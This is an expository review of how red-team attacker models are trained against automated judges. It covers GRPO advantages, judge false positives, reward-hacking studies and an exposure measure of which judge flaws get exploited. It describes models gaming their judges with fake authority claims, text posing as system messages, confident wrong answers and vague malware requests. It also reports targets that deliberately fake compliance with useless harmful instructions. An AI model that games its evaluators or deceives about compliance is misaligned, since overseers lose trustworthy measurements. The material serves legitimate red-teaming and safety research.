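# Judge ensembles and uncertainty-aware rewards for training red-team attacker models

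## How an attacker model is trained against a judge

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before users or real adversaries do. With language models, it usually involves writing inputs that get a model to do something its developers don't want, such as producing abusive text, leaking private data, or obeying instructions planted in a web page. People do this well but slowly, so automated red teaming uses a second language model, the attacker policy, and trains it with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an input, the model under test (the target) replies, and the attacker earns a reward if the reply is a failure.

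Training an attacker model requires many thousands of decisions about whether an attack succeeded, so developers use an automated judge to make them. Judges make mistakes, and an attacker can raise its reward by triggering those mistakes instead of finding real failures, which is called judge exploitation. One remedy is a judge ensemble, in which a formula combines several judges' scores into one reward. Another is to cut the reward where the judges disagree or are unsure. Most experiments on both remedies come from related settings, such as training chat models on human preferences or training models to solve mathematics problems, so applying their results to attackers requires some care.

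The basic arrangement comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a much smaller model fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies. Prompting a language model for questions to ask someone produced half a million test questions, and the judge classified 3.7% of the replies as offensive. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised that to over 40%, but 78% of the questions in that run contained the same word, because the attacker had converged on a theme that worked.

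### Goal, attacker, target and judge

Current systems add a fourth part, an explicit goal, which is a description of the failure that the attacker should provoke. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, a benchmark that puts five reinforcement-learning methods for red teaming into one framework, write a single attempt as a chain of draws:

$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{D}, \quad a \sim \pi_{\text{attacker}}(\cdot \mid s_0), \quad y \sim \pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid s_0, a), \quad r \sim \pi_{\text{judge}}(\cdot \mid s_0, a, y)$$

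A starting prompt $s_0$ comes from a dataset (in goal-based systems it includes the goal), the attacker writes $a$, the target answers with $y$, and the judge produces a report $r$ on the exchange. The report may be a single number, a pair of scores, such as one for toxicity and one for gibberish, or several paragraphs of reasoning from a large model. A further step extracts the reward from the report, and this is where ensembles and uncertainty penalties are applied.

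*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten attackers, one for each style of attack, with a reward from the safety classifier Llama Guard. In the main setup, the classifier read only the attacker's prompt and gave a reward of 1 if the prompt was unsafe. This saves compute because training never queries a target model, but it also means the reward contains no information on whether any model complied. The target's replies are used only at test time, when a selection algorithm learns from them which of the ten styles works on that model.

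### One training step

The attacker's objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{g,\, y \sim \pi}\,[\, r(g, y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $y$ the exchange between attacker and target, $r(g,y)$ the reward from the judge's verdict, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker's distribution over texts has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Perez and colleagues added such a penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward text. Zheng and colleagues found it essential in their ablations, while Ziakas and colleagues left it out for efficiency. The penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so a fluent,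 ordinary-looking prompt that happens to fool the judge incurs very little penalty.

Older systems estimate how good an attempt was with the help of a second network, the critic, which learns to predict reward. Many recent ones use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models on mathematics. GRPO drops the critic. The attacker writes a whole group of attempts for the same goal, and each attempt's score counts only relative to the others:

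$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the group size. Suppose the attacker writes eight attempts for one goal and the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The numbers below are invented, and the training algorithm has no access to the second column.

| Attempt | What the target really did | Judge's score | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect judge |
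|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 2 | did not fail | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | failed | 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 to 8 | did not fail | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Two of the eight scores are 1, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433, which gives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the attempts that scored and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for the rest. (This divides the squared deviations by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven would give 1.62 and −0.54. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026) writes into the formula, so that a group with identical scores doesn't cause a division by zero.)

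The update then raises the probability of every token in attempts 1 and 2 and lowers it in the other six. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to limit how much a single step can change the model. With a typical clipping constant of 0.2, a token in a rewarded attempt contributes no further gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. The update reinforces attempt 2, which found nothing, as strongly as attempt 1, and it discourages attempt 3, which broke the target.

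Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. If exactly one scores, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. A lone mistake by the judge is reinforced just as strongly, which is a problem with targets that seldom fail. The division also removes the scale of the rewards. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a well-formed one that fails and −0.2 for output from which no attack can be parsed. In a group with seven well-formed failures and one malformed output, the malformed one gets an advantage of −2.65. The gap of 0.2 then counts as much as the gap between success and failure, because nothing else in the group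 varied. Ziakas and colleagues subtract the group mean but skip the division, so their advantages in the worked example would be 0.75 and −0.25.

### Counting the judge's errors

Calling the judge's verdict on attempt 2 a mistake requires a more reliable verdict to compare it with. The reference label is this trusted verdict, which comes from people or from a check that settles the question. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference labels sorts the eight attempts into four cells.

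| | Reference label: target failed | Reference label: target did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge counts a success** | true positive (1 attempt) | false positive (1 attempt) |
| **Judge counts no success** | false negative (1 attempt) | true negative (5 attempts) |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, which is the top row divided by the total, or 2 of 8 (25%). Many papers instead count a goal as a success if any of several attempts at it works, which gives higher figures. Precision is the share of the counted successes that are real, here 1 of 2. An accurate attack success rate does not guarantee an accurate reward. In this example the true failure rate is also 25%, but half of the attacker's positive feedback went to an attempt that had not really succeeded.

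A judge can have a low false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, and still have low precision. HarmAug-Guard, a small safety classifier, flagged only 7.2% of the harmless requests in one benchmark of real user prompts, but more than half of its flags were false because harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by about thirteen to one.

Work on reward errors uses two sign conventions. When the attacker is being trained, a high reward means that the judge classified the target's reply as a violation, so the harmful error is a false positive, which rewards the attacker for a failed attack. When the target is being trained to be safer, a high reward means that the judge classified the target's reply as acceptable, so the harmful error is a false negative, which rewards the target for a violation the judge missed. The same classifier can therefore be a decent judge for training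 one model and a poor one for training the other.

Perez and colleagues ranked the errors differently, treating false negatives as worse even for red teaming, because people can check flagged cases and discard the false alarms but won't see the failures the judge missed. That seems right if the judge only filters a finished list of test cases. It is less convincing when the judge provides the reward, because false positives then change which test cases the attacker writes next, and people who check the list later may find few real failures in it. False negatives still matter in that setting, as in Attempt 3, where training steered the attacker away from a weakness it had already found.

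### Kinds of judge and what they can see

The usual judge is a trained safety classifier, a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to output a score or a category. Classifiers are fast and need no instructions, but what they can recognise depends on their training data and the text the developer passes in. Padmakumar and colleagues note that content-safety datasets contain few if any examples of malware generation, data theft and similar behaviour. Perez and colleagues got poor accuracy from classifiers that ignored the earlier dialogue. The choice of classifier can also determine whether an attacker learns anything useful. When *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) replaced Llama Guard with a hate-speech classifier, the attacker produced false positives.

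A general language model with a written rubric can judge goals that no classifier was built for. Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, had a large model write five yes/no questions for each goal, worded so that "yes" means the target did the forbidden thing. A judge model then applied the questions to the target's replies. They tried two judges: Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they were also training as the attacker, and the target itself. The target was generally the better judge, which is surprising because an attack that has just got past a model might be expected to fool it again as a grader. Size may explain some of the difference, since two of the three targets were larger than Qwen3-8B and the third was Qwen3-8B itself, which made the two judges the same model. A rubric judge can also recognize that a reply looks like a working exploit without being able to tell whether the exploit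 works.

Other judges are exact checks, which are ordinary programs that look for a pattern. An early example from Perez and colleagues is a function that tests whether a reply contains a social security number. The open-source scanner garak includes a collection of such checks, called detectors. An exact check tests for its pattern precisely, but the pattern may not match the harm closely. Garak's malware detector only tests whether the reply contains code, because whether code is malicious depends on who runs it and why. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker directly on that detector, it learned to make vague requests for an innocent-sounding script, and the detector counted the target's code as a success. The detector also missed real code, particularly in languages that its patterns didn't cover. A cruder check, which Ziakas and colleagues used for some of their evaluations,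 matches the reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a successful attack, presumably even if the reply is useless.

The NVIDIA group therefore kept the detectors out of the reward for its general-purpose model and used them only for measurement. On the kinds of goal used in training, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, against 33.9% for the same model without training. These attempts were scored by a larger judge, using rubrics written by the same process as the training rubrics. On new goals, scored by garak's detectors, the figures were 29.4% and 20.9%. Some of this smaller gain may be improvement that carries over to a different judge, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the judge because the goals changed too. For some new goals, the prompts had drifted so far from what the detector was built to detect that neither model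 succeeded at all. Based on its own inspection, the group reported no significant reward hacking by the rubric-trained attacker.

### One attack, two verdicts

An experiment from OpenAI shows most clearly how much a success rate depends on the judge. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wanted attackers that, unlike the 2022 attacker, don't settle on one trick. They had a language model generate thousands of specific goals, each with its own criterion, and turned each criterion into a yes/no question about the target's reply. They used the judge's probability of "yes" as the reward. For attacks meant to draw out unsafe content, they averaged that probability with the score of OpenAI's general moderation classifier. Further reward terms favored attempts that differed from the attacker's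 earlier ones.

The moderation classifier scored plain 2022-style reinforcement learning as successful 96% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.02. Prompting without training succeeded 1% of the time with a diversity of 0.24, and the full method fell in between, at 79% and 0.14. When Beutel and colleagues scored success by the goal-specific questions instead, plain reinforcement learning's success rate fell from 96% to 0. Their own variants succeeded 3% to 15% of the time, because the attackers had mostly learned to satisfy the moderation half of the reward and ignore the other half. The moderation verdicts were not necessarily false positives, since the target may well have produced unsafe text other than what the goal described, and the plain attacker was never rewarded for meeting the goal. A success rate is meaningful only once someone has specified which failure counts. Beutel and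 colleagues warn that an attacker in this kind of setup can score by beating the grader instead of the target, and they call this an open problem.

As a precaution, researchers often measure an attacker's success with a held-out judge, one that never supplies reward. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) did this with DialTree, a system for multi-turn attacks described in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. They first fine-tuned the attacker on 397 example dialogues because it otherwise often refused to attack. They then trained it with GRPO, in groups of up to 32 dialogues, against a target with only a billion parameters. A dialogue earned a reward of 1 if HarmAug-Guard's harm score went above 0.5 at any turn, and 0 otherwise. For testing, they used GPT-4o, which rated replies from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a success. Across twelve other targets,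 the attacker's success rate was 81.5%, up from about 37% after fine-tuning alone.

That is decent evidence that the attacker learned more than HarmAug-Guard's quirks, though HarmAug-Guard and GPT-4o may both misclassify some of the same harmless replies as harmful. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters and report substantial agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 74.7%. The comparison covers 132 exchanges from 30 dialogues, and the raters were three of the paper's authors.

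## How training finds a judge's false positives

When a target rarely fails, most of the successes the judge counts can be false positives even before training starts. Reinforcement learning then teaches the attacker to produce more of whatever was rewarded, which raises the judge's error rate further. The best measurements of this effect come from models trained on mathematics, where an exact check can catch every mistake the judge makes.

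### Base rates

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that really make the target fail, TPR the judge's true positive rate (the share of those real failures that it counts) and FPR its false positive rate. Out of all attempts, the judge correctly counts $p \cdot \text{TPR}$ and wrongly counts $(1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

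A fairly good judge might have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. If 2% of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts include 20 successes, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which adds 49 false positives. Its precision is 18/67, or about 0.27.

A fixed judge becomes a worse reward as the target becomes safer. Suppose the developer makes the target ten times safer, so that only 0.2% of attempts succeed. Per 1,000 attempts, the judge now counts an average of 1.8 real failures and 49.9 false ones, and precision drops to about 0.03. The measured attack success rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.2%. A precision of one half would require an FPR of about 1.8% against the first target and 0.18% against the second.

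The same formula written as odds separates what the attacker and target contribute from what the judge contributes:

$$\frac{\text{real successes counted}}{\text{false successes counted}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

With the numbers above, the second fraction is 18. Training can raise $p$ as the attacker gets better at breaking the target, which improves precision. It can also raise the FPR. Both increase the reward, so a rising reward curve doesn't show which happened.

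### Why a measured error rate stops applying

Training the attacker can change a judge's FPR even though the judge's weights stay fixed, because the FPR is an average over failed attempts and training changes which kinds of failed attempts the attacker produces. For example, using invented numbers, if a judge accepts 90% of one kind of failed attempt and 4.1% of the rest, and that kind makes up 1% of failed attempts, the FPR is about 5%, which looks fine in a validation report. If training raises that kind to half of all failed attempts, the FPR becomes 47%. At $p$ = 0.02, precision falls from 0.27 to about 0.04.

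Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias depends on features of the output, such as its length or a flattering tone. Similar outputs get a similar bias each time, so the model can learn to produce more of them. Reward hacking can be defined as a period in which the average bias rises while the average true reward stays flat or falls. The noise term matters less here. If it is independent of what the model wrote, it makes individual updates less accurate, but the model can't learn to increase it.

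To watch this happen, Wang and colleagues built a testbed with biases they planted themselves. One judge scores the answer normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature: particular words, a particular layout, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with one bias at a time. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of task and bias, starting between steps 68 and 478.

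Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training became common sooner, presumably because rewarding those answers also reinforced the features. With only six cases, this pattern is suggestive at best. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the ordinary judge raised it to 47.4.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

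In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard reference for this problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between answers to predict the one people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

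They measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The first formula is for reinforcement learning and the second is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each method has its own fitted values of $\alpha$, which sets how fast the true gain grows at first, and $\beta$, which sets how soon it starts to fall. The second formula peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so it took more optimisation before the gold score fell.

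Gao and colleagues also explain why noise alone can't account for the decline in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the true reward on average, but by less than it raises the proxy score. When the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the true reward rises half as much. They attribute most of the decline to outputs drifting away from the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality.

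Their result on the KL penalty matters for attacker training, where such penalties are common. In their setup, a penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

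*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a follow-up that accounts for the amount of preference data, derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Optimising beyond a divergence of about $\log M$ adds no achievable gain and risks exploiting the proxy. Collecting more labels raises this limit slowly, since ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

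These curves describe how much true reward a model loses on average as it moves away from its starting point, but they don't predict which of a judge's mistakes the model will move towards.

### Which mistake a model finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to make that prediction before training starts. A mistake can earn reward only if the model produces the output in question and the judge then accepts it. Their measure, exposure, multiplies the two rates:

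$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR}$$

Propensity is the share of the starting model's answers that follow a given pattern, FPR is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256). Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that answers with that pattern receive per step at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with integer answers. A language-model judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate rule-based checker recorded whether the answers were actually correct. The researchers tracked 14 types of worthless answer that earlier work had shown can fool such judges, including stray punctuation, random characters, bare assertions of correctness and text made to look like a system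 message.

Left alone, the model produced an answer from one of the 14 families in only 19 of 174,760 samples. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and appeared once at each rate across three versions of the starting model. This let the researchers separate how often the model wrote a pattern from how easily that pattern fooled the judge. The planted answers made up a large share of the fine-tuning data, about a quarter.

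The study had 36 main runs and seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting models. Nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls with nothing planted. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of all test answers that were wrong in that way and accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks.

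The attacker exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate (FPR) in only six. In five runs, that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity. The attacker did not exploit the judge in the controls.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over FPR in separating patterns that get exploited at all from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.974 against 0.937 for FPR alone. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The judge's ordinary accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, worse than guessing. One judge, fine-tuned for checking answers, had a higher balanced accuracy than the original model, 97.9% against 93.3%, but the model in training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs and the original in only one.

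A later set of six runs is in some ways more convincing, because each run planted only two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and the pairs were chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler scores. Two of these runs, both with the same judge, show how the arithmetic works.

| Run | Pattern | Propensity | Judge's FPR | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
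| A | Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes, at step 60 |
| A | Claim of a proof, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| B | Claim of a proof, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes, at step 60 |
| B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

In run A, the losing pattern was more likely to fool the judge, and in run B, the model wrote the losing pattern more often. The product of these two rates correctly identified the winning pattern in all six runs.

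Across the main runs, doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. No pattern that started below 1.92 undeserved rewards per step grew into exploitation within the 300 training steps. That threshold depends on run length and batch size, so it can't be used as a safety limit for other systems.

Patching a judge's flaws one at a time looks less promising given what happened after the first pattern took over. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected that pattern, the model switched to a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. In several other runs, a second pattern overtook the first. These second patterns had low exposure at the start but fooled the judge more reliably. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, only a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could still become more common.

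### Why hard prompts matter

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight tries. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times in eight. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, only the run on hard problems had exploitation.

The group-relative advantage from GRPO explains at least some of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, the advantage of an accepted answer is

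$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

An accepted answer's advantage is about 2.5 when it is the only one accepted in a group of eight (slightly below the earlier 2.65, because this version divides the sum of squared deviations by seven) and about 0.94 when four are accepted. A worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only accepted one in its group on a hard problem, but on an easy problem several correct answers are accepted too, so its advantage is smaller.

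A second effect, which may matter more, is that training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, so a pattern that fools the judge half the time would be accepted less often than an honest attempt. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23%, so the same pattern would be accepted far more often than an honest attempt. Lyu and colleagues found that the judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets. However, the two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

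Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but this would not remove the effect. An accepted answer would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones.

### Fluent wrong answers and better judges

Stray punctuation is easy to filter out once someone has thought of it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a kind of exploitation that would be much harder to filter. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, with nothing planted, against judges that saw the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The wrong answers the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, confident solutions with a flawed plan or an arithmetic mistake. In one, every step was right except the final sum.

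Judge acceptance of answers to test problems rose in all 11 settings where it was logged. Average test accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value in any of the 12 settings, and it collapsed under the weaker judges. The table covers the seven judges used with the smaller model, whose accuracy began at 0.33.

| Judge | AUC before training | FPR before training | FPR in steps 101–150 | Share of test answers accepted, step 0 → 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
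|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 |

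The two FPR columns show the same effect as the invented example earlier, this time in real data. The judges' false positive rates doubled or tripled even though their weights and acceptance thresholds stayed fixed.

Accuracy on the training samples was a misleading measure of learning. It rose in 11 of the 12 settings, but in the four of these that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the model's random samples concentrating on the answer that was already most likely, and the model's best single answer had hardly improved.

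Better judges were exploited less. Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the fraction of the judge's remaining room for error that training had used up by steps 101 to 150. Across the 12 settings, depth had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less, but size alone predicted depth poorly. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

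Twelve settings are too few to establish that judge quality matters rather than the capability gap between the judge and the model it is judging. Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance count against the gap explanation, since the setting with the larger gap was exploited sooner in both. But the formal comparison could not separate the two explanations, either for how deep exploitation went or for how soon it began. The settings also share judges and models, so the intervals are narrower than they should be. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved the problems about as well as that model, so the experiments provide little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a strong model.

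A control run with the exact answer as reward tested whether the judge's reward caused the flat accuracy. The larger model's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judge's reward was the cause for that model. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the exact reward, so the judge can't be the only reason its accuracy stayed flat.

### From mathematics to attackers

Neither mathematics study trained an attacker, so applying their results to red teaming is an inference. The main reason to make it is that an attacker rarely succeeds against a robust target, much as a model rarely solves hard problems. If attempts are independent, then with the 2% success rate and the judge from the start of this section, about three-quarters of the groups of eight with any counted success have exactly one. That single counted success gets the largest possible advantage, and it is false 73% of the time.

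There are also reasons for caution. A model solving mathematics problems writes the text that the judge reads, whereas an attacker usually has to get the target to write it. How likely a pattern is to appear therefore depends on both the attacker and the target, and some judge-fooling outputs may be hard to elicit. Both mathematics studies trained small models without a KL penalty. The clearest evidence for exposure comes from patterns that researchers planted because the model hardly ever produced them on its own.

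Padmakumar and colleagues saw little reward hacking in their general-purpose attacker and suggest that its detailed prompts and varied rubrics acted as regularisers. This would fit the exposure account, because a trick that fools the rubric for one goal earns no reward on goals whose rubrics reject it, so its average FPR stays low. An attacker trained on a single goal lacks this protection, and the researchers saw more hacking in early single-goal experiments.

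Judges make mistakes during attacker training. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) confirmed 274 cases in which a judge credited an attack that missed its goal. They note that such an error doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it.

Proving that would take measurements throughout training. A researcher could collect the false positives of an untrained attacker, sort them into kinds, and measure how often the attacker and target together produce each kind and how often the judge counts it. Before training starts, the researcher should record which kind they expect to grow first. People, or an exact check such as whether the target revealed a planted secret, would then label random samples of attempts from early and late in training, including attempts the judge rejected. If the attacker is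 exploiting the judge, the FPR should rise along with the reward, and the kind with the highest exposure should grow first. Training a second attacker with the exact check as its reward would show how many real failures could be found. Repeating the experiment with a weak target and a robust one would test whether difficulty matters for attackers as it did for mathematics.

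## What judge errors look like in red teaming

A red-teaming system can record a false positive for several unrelated reasons, and the table gives a harmless example of each. The cake recipe and the phone number are based on illustrations from Liu and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a guarded financial-services application. The other three are invented.

| Error | Harmless example | What would catch it |
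|---|---|---|
| A refusal or empty answer scored as harm | The goal is a rude limerick about a colleague. The target declines and offers a friendly one, and the judge counts a success. | A judge that compares the reply with the request |
| Harmful-sounding but useless text | The goal is instructions for opening a locked filing cabinet. The target gives confident steps that need a tool that doesn't exist. | An expert, or a test of the steps |
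| A real violation credited to the wrong goal | The goal is a chocolate-cake recipe. The reply gives someone's email address and phone number but no recipe. | A question about the chosen goal only |
| An attempt that breaks the rules of the test | The attacker has to get a certain phone number past a privacy filter, and it changes the last digit. | A check that the exact number is in the attack |
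| A service failure scored as a win | The target times out, and the scoring script counts any reply without a refusal as a success. | A rule that missing replies earn nothing |

If the judge reads only the target's reply, making it more accurate won't help with a timeout or a changed phone number. Separate checks on the attack text and the service can catch both. The other errors are harder to rule out because the judge has to interpret both the attack's goal and what the target supplied.

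Counting useless text as a successful attack is an error only under some definitions of success. A developer testing whether the target will go along with a harmful request can reasonably count such text as a failure by the target, but one testing whether the target gives dangerous help can't. Human labellers have to follow one of these definitions, so two studies can report different judge precision for the same outputs.

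### Checking that an attempt is valid

In some of the attacks that Liu and colleagues studied, the attacker receives a piece of personal data, such as a phone number, and has to write it in a form that a detector misses. Leaving the number out would also evade the detector, so the reward first checks that the number is there. An exact match is too strict because an attacker can disguise a number with unusual characters or separators and still leave it readable.

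Liu and colleagues compared more flexible checkers on 800 pairs of a value and an attacker-written text. An older language-model checker reported the value as present in 13.5% of the texts that didn't contain it. Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of written answers, made that mistake in 2.5% of those texts and missed the value in 3% of the valid attacks. Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.8 had similar error rates, 3% and 3.5%, but typically took 3.6 seconds per check, compared with 0.18 seconds for Jev.

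Their system also uses fail-closed scoring, which treats a missing measurement as a failed attack. If the target returns nothing, or the software can't parse the judge's output, the attempt gets a reward of zero. The trainer then leaves that attempt out of the update. Otherwise, the zero would give it a negative advantage relative to better-scoring attempts, and the attacker would learn to avoid a prompt whose effect nobody had measured.

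### Agreement with the existing judge

Opus 4.8 judged conversational goals in this system. The scoring considered the chosen goal and its success criterion, and vetoed breaks that Opus attributed to an unrelated failure. Opus still sometimes credited the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues collected credited breaks where Opus's written rationale suggested a mismatch, and one of them read the goal, criterion and reply in each case. All 274 candidates were false positives.

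Jev rejected 223 of the 274 confirmed mistakes, or 81%. A judge that rejected everything would have caught all of them, so this figure needs a comparison. On the general collection of logged exchanges, Jev rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited. The difference suggests that Jev was not simply stricter than Opus.

A developer who compared the two candidate judges only by their agreement with Opus would have picked Laya over Jev. Jev agreed with Opus on 80.3% of the logged exchanges. Laya, a small model that Liu and colleagues trained on nearly 50,000 of Opus's verdicts, agreed on 92.3% of the exchanges set aside for testing. But agreement with Opus doesn't show that a judge is correct, and a model trained on Opus's verdicts may learn its mistakes too. Whether Laya did is unknown, because the study reports results on the 274 cases only for Jev.

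The 274 cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often Opus credits the wrong goal. Only one reviewer confirmed them. Liu and colleagues did not train an attacker with Jev as its judge. An attacker trained that way might earn fewer false rewards, or it might find Jev's mistakes instead of Opus's.

### Targets that fake a failure

Some models respond to harmful requests with deliberately flawed instructions that sound harmful but are useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) includes one example in which the model QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

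To measure how often models pretend to comply, researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three explicit options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with a flawed answer. Many models often chose to pretend, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. The researchers found no clear cause for the differences, and neither reasoning nor a general tendency to lie explained them. Because the researchers offered pretending as an option, these rates may not match how often models do it unprompted.

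In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to write fakes, removed the refusals, and ran eight judges on the rest. The fakes fooled all eight, including two designed to separate compliance from accuracy. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard was fooled least often, which the researchers attribute to its high false negative rate.

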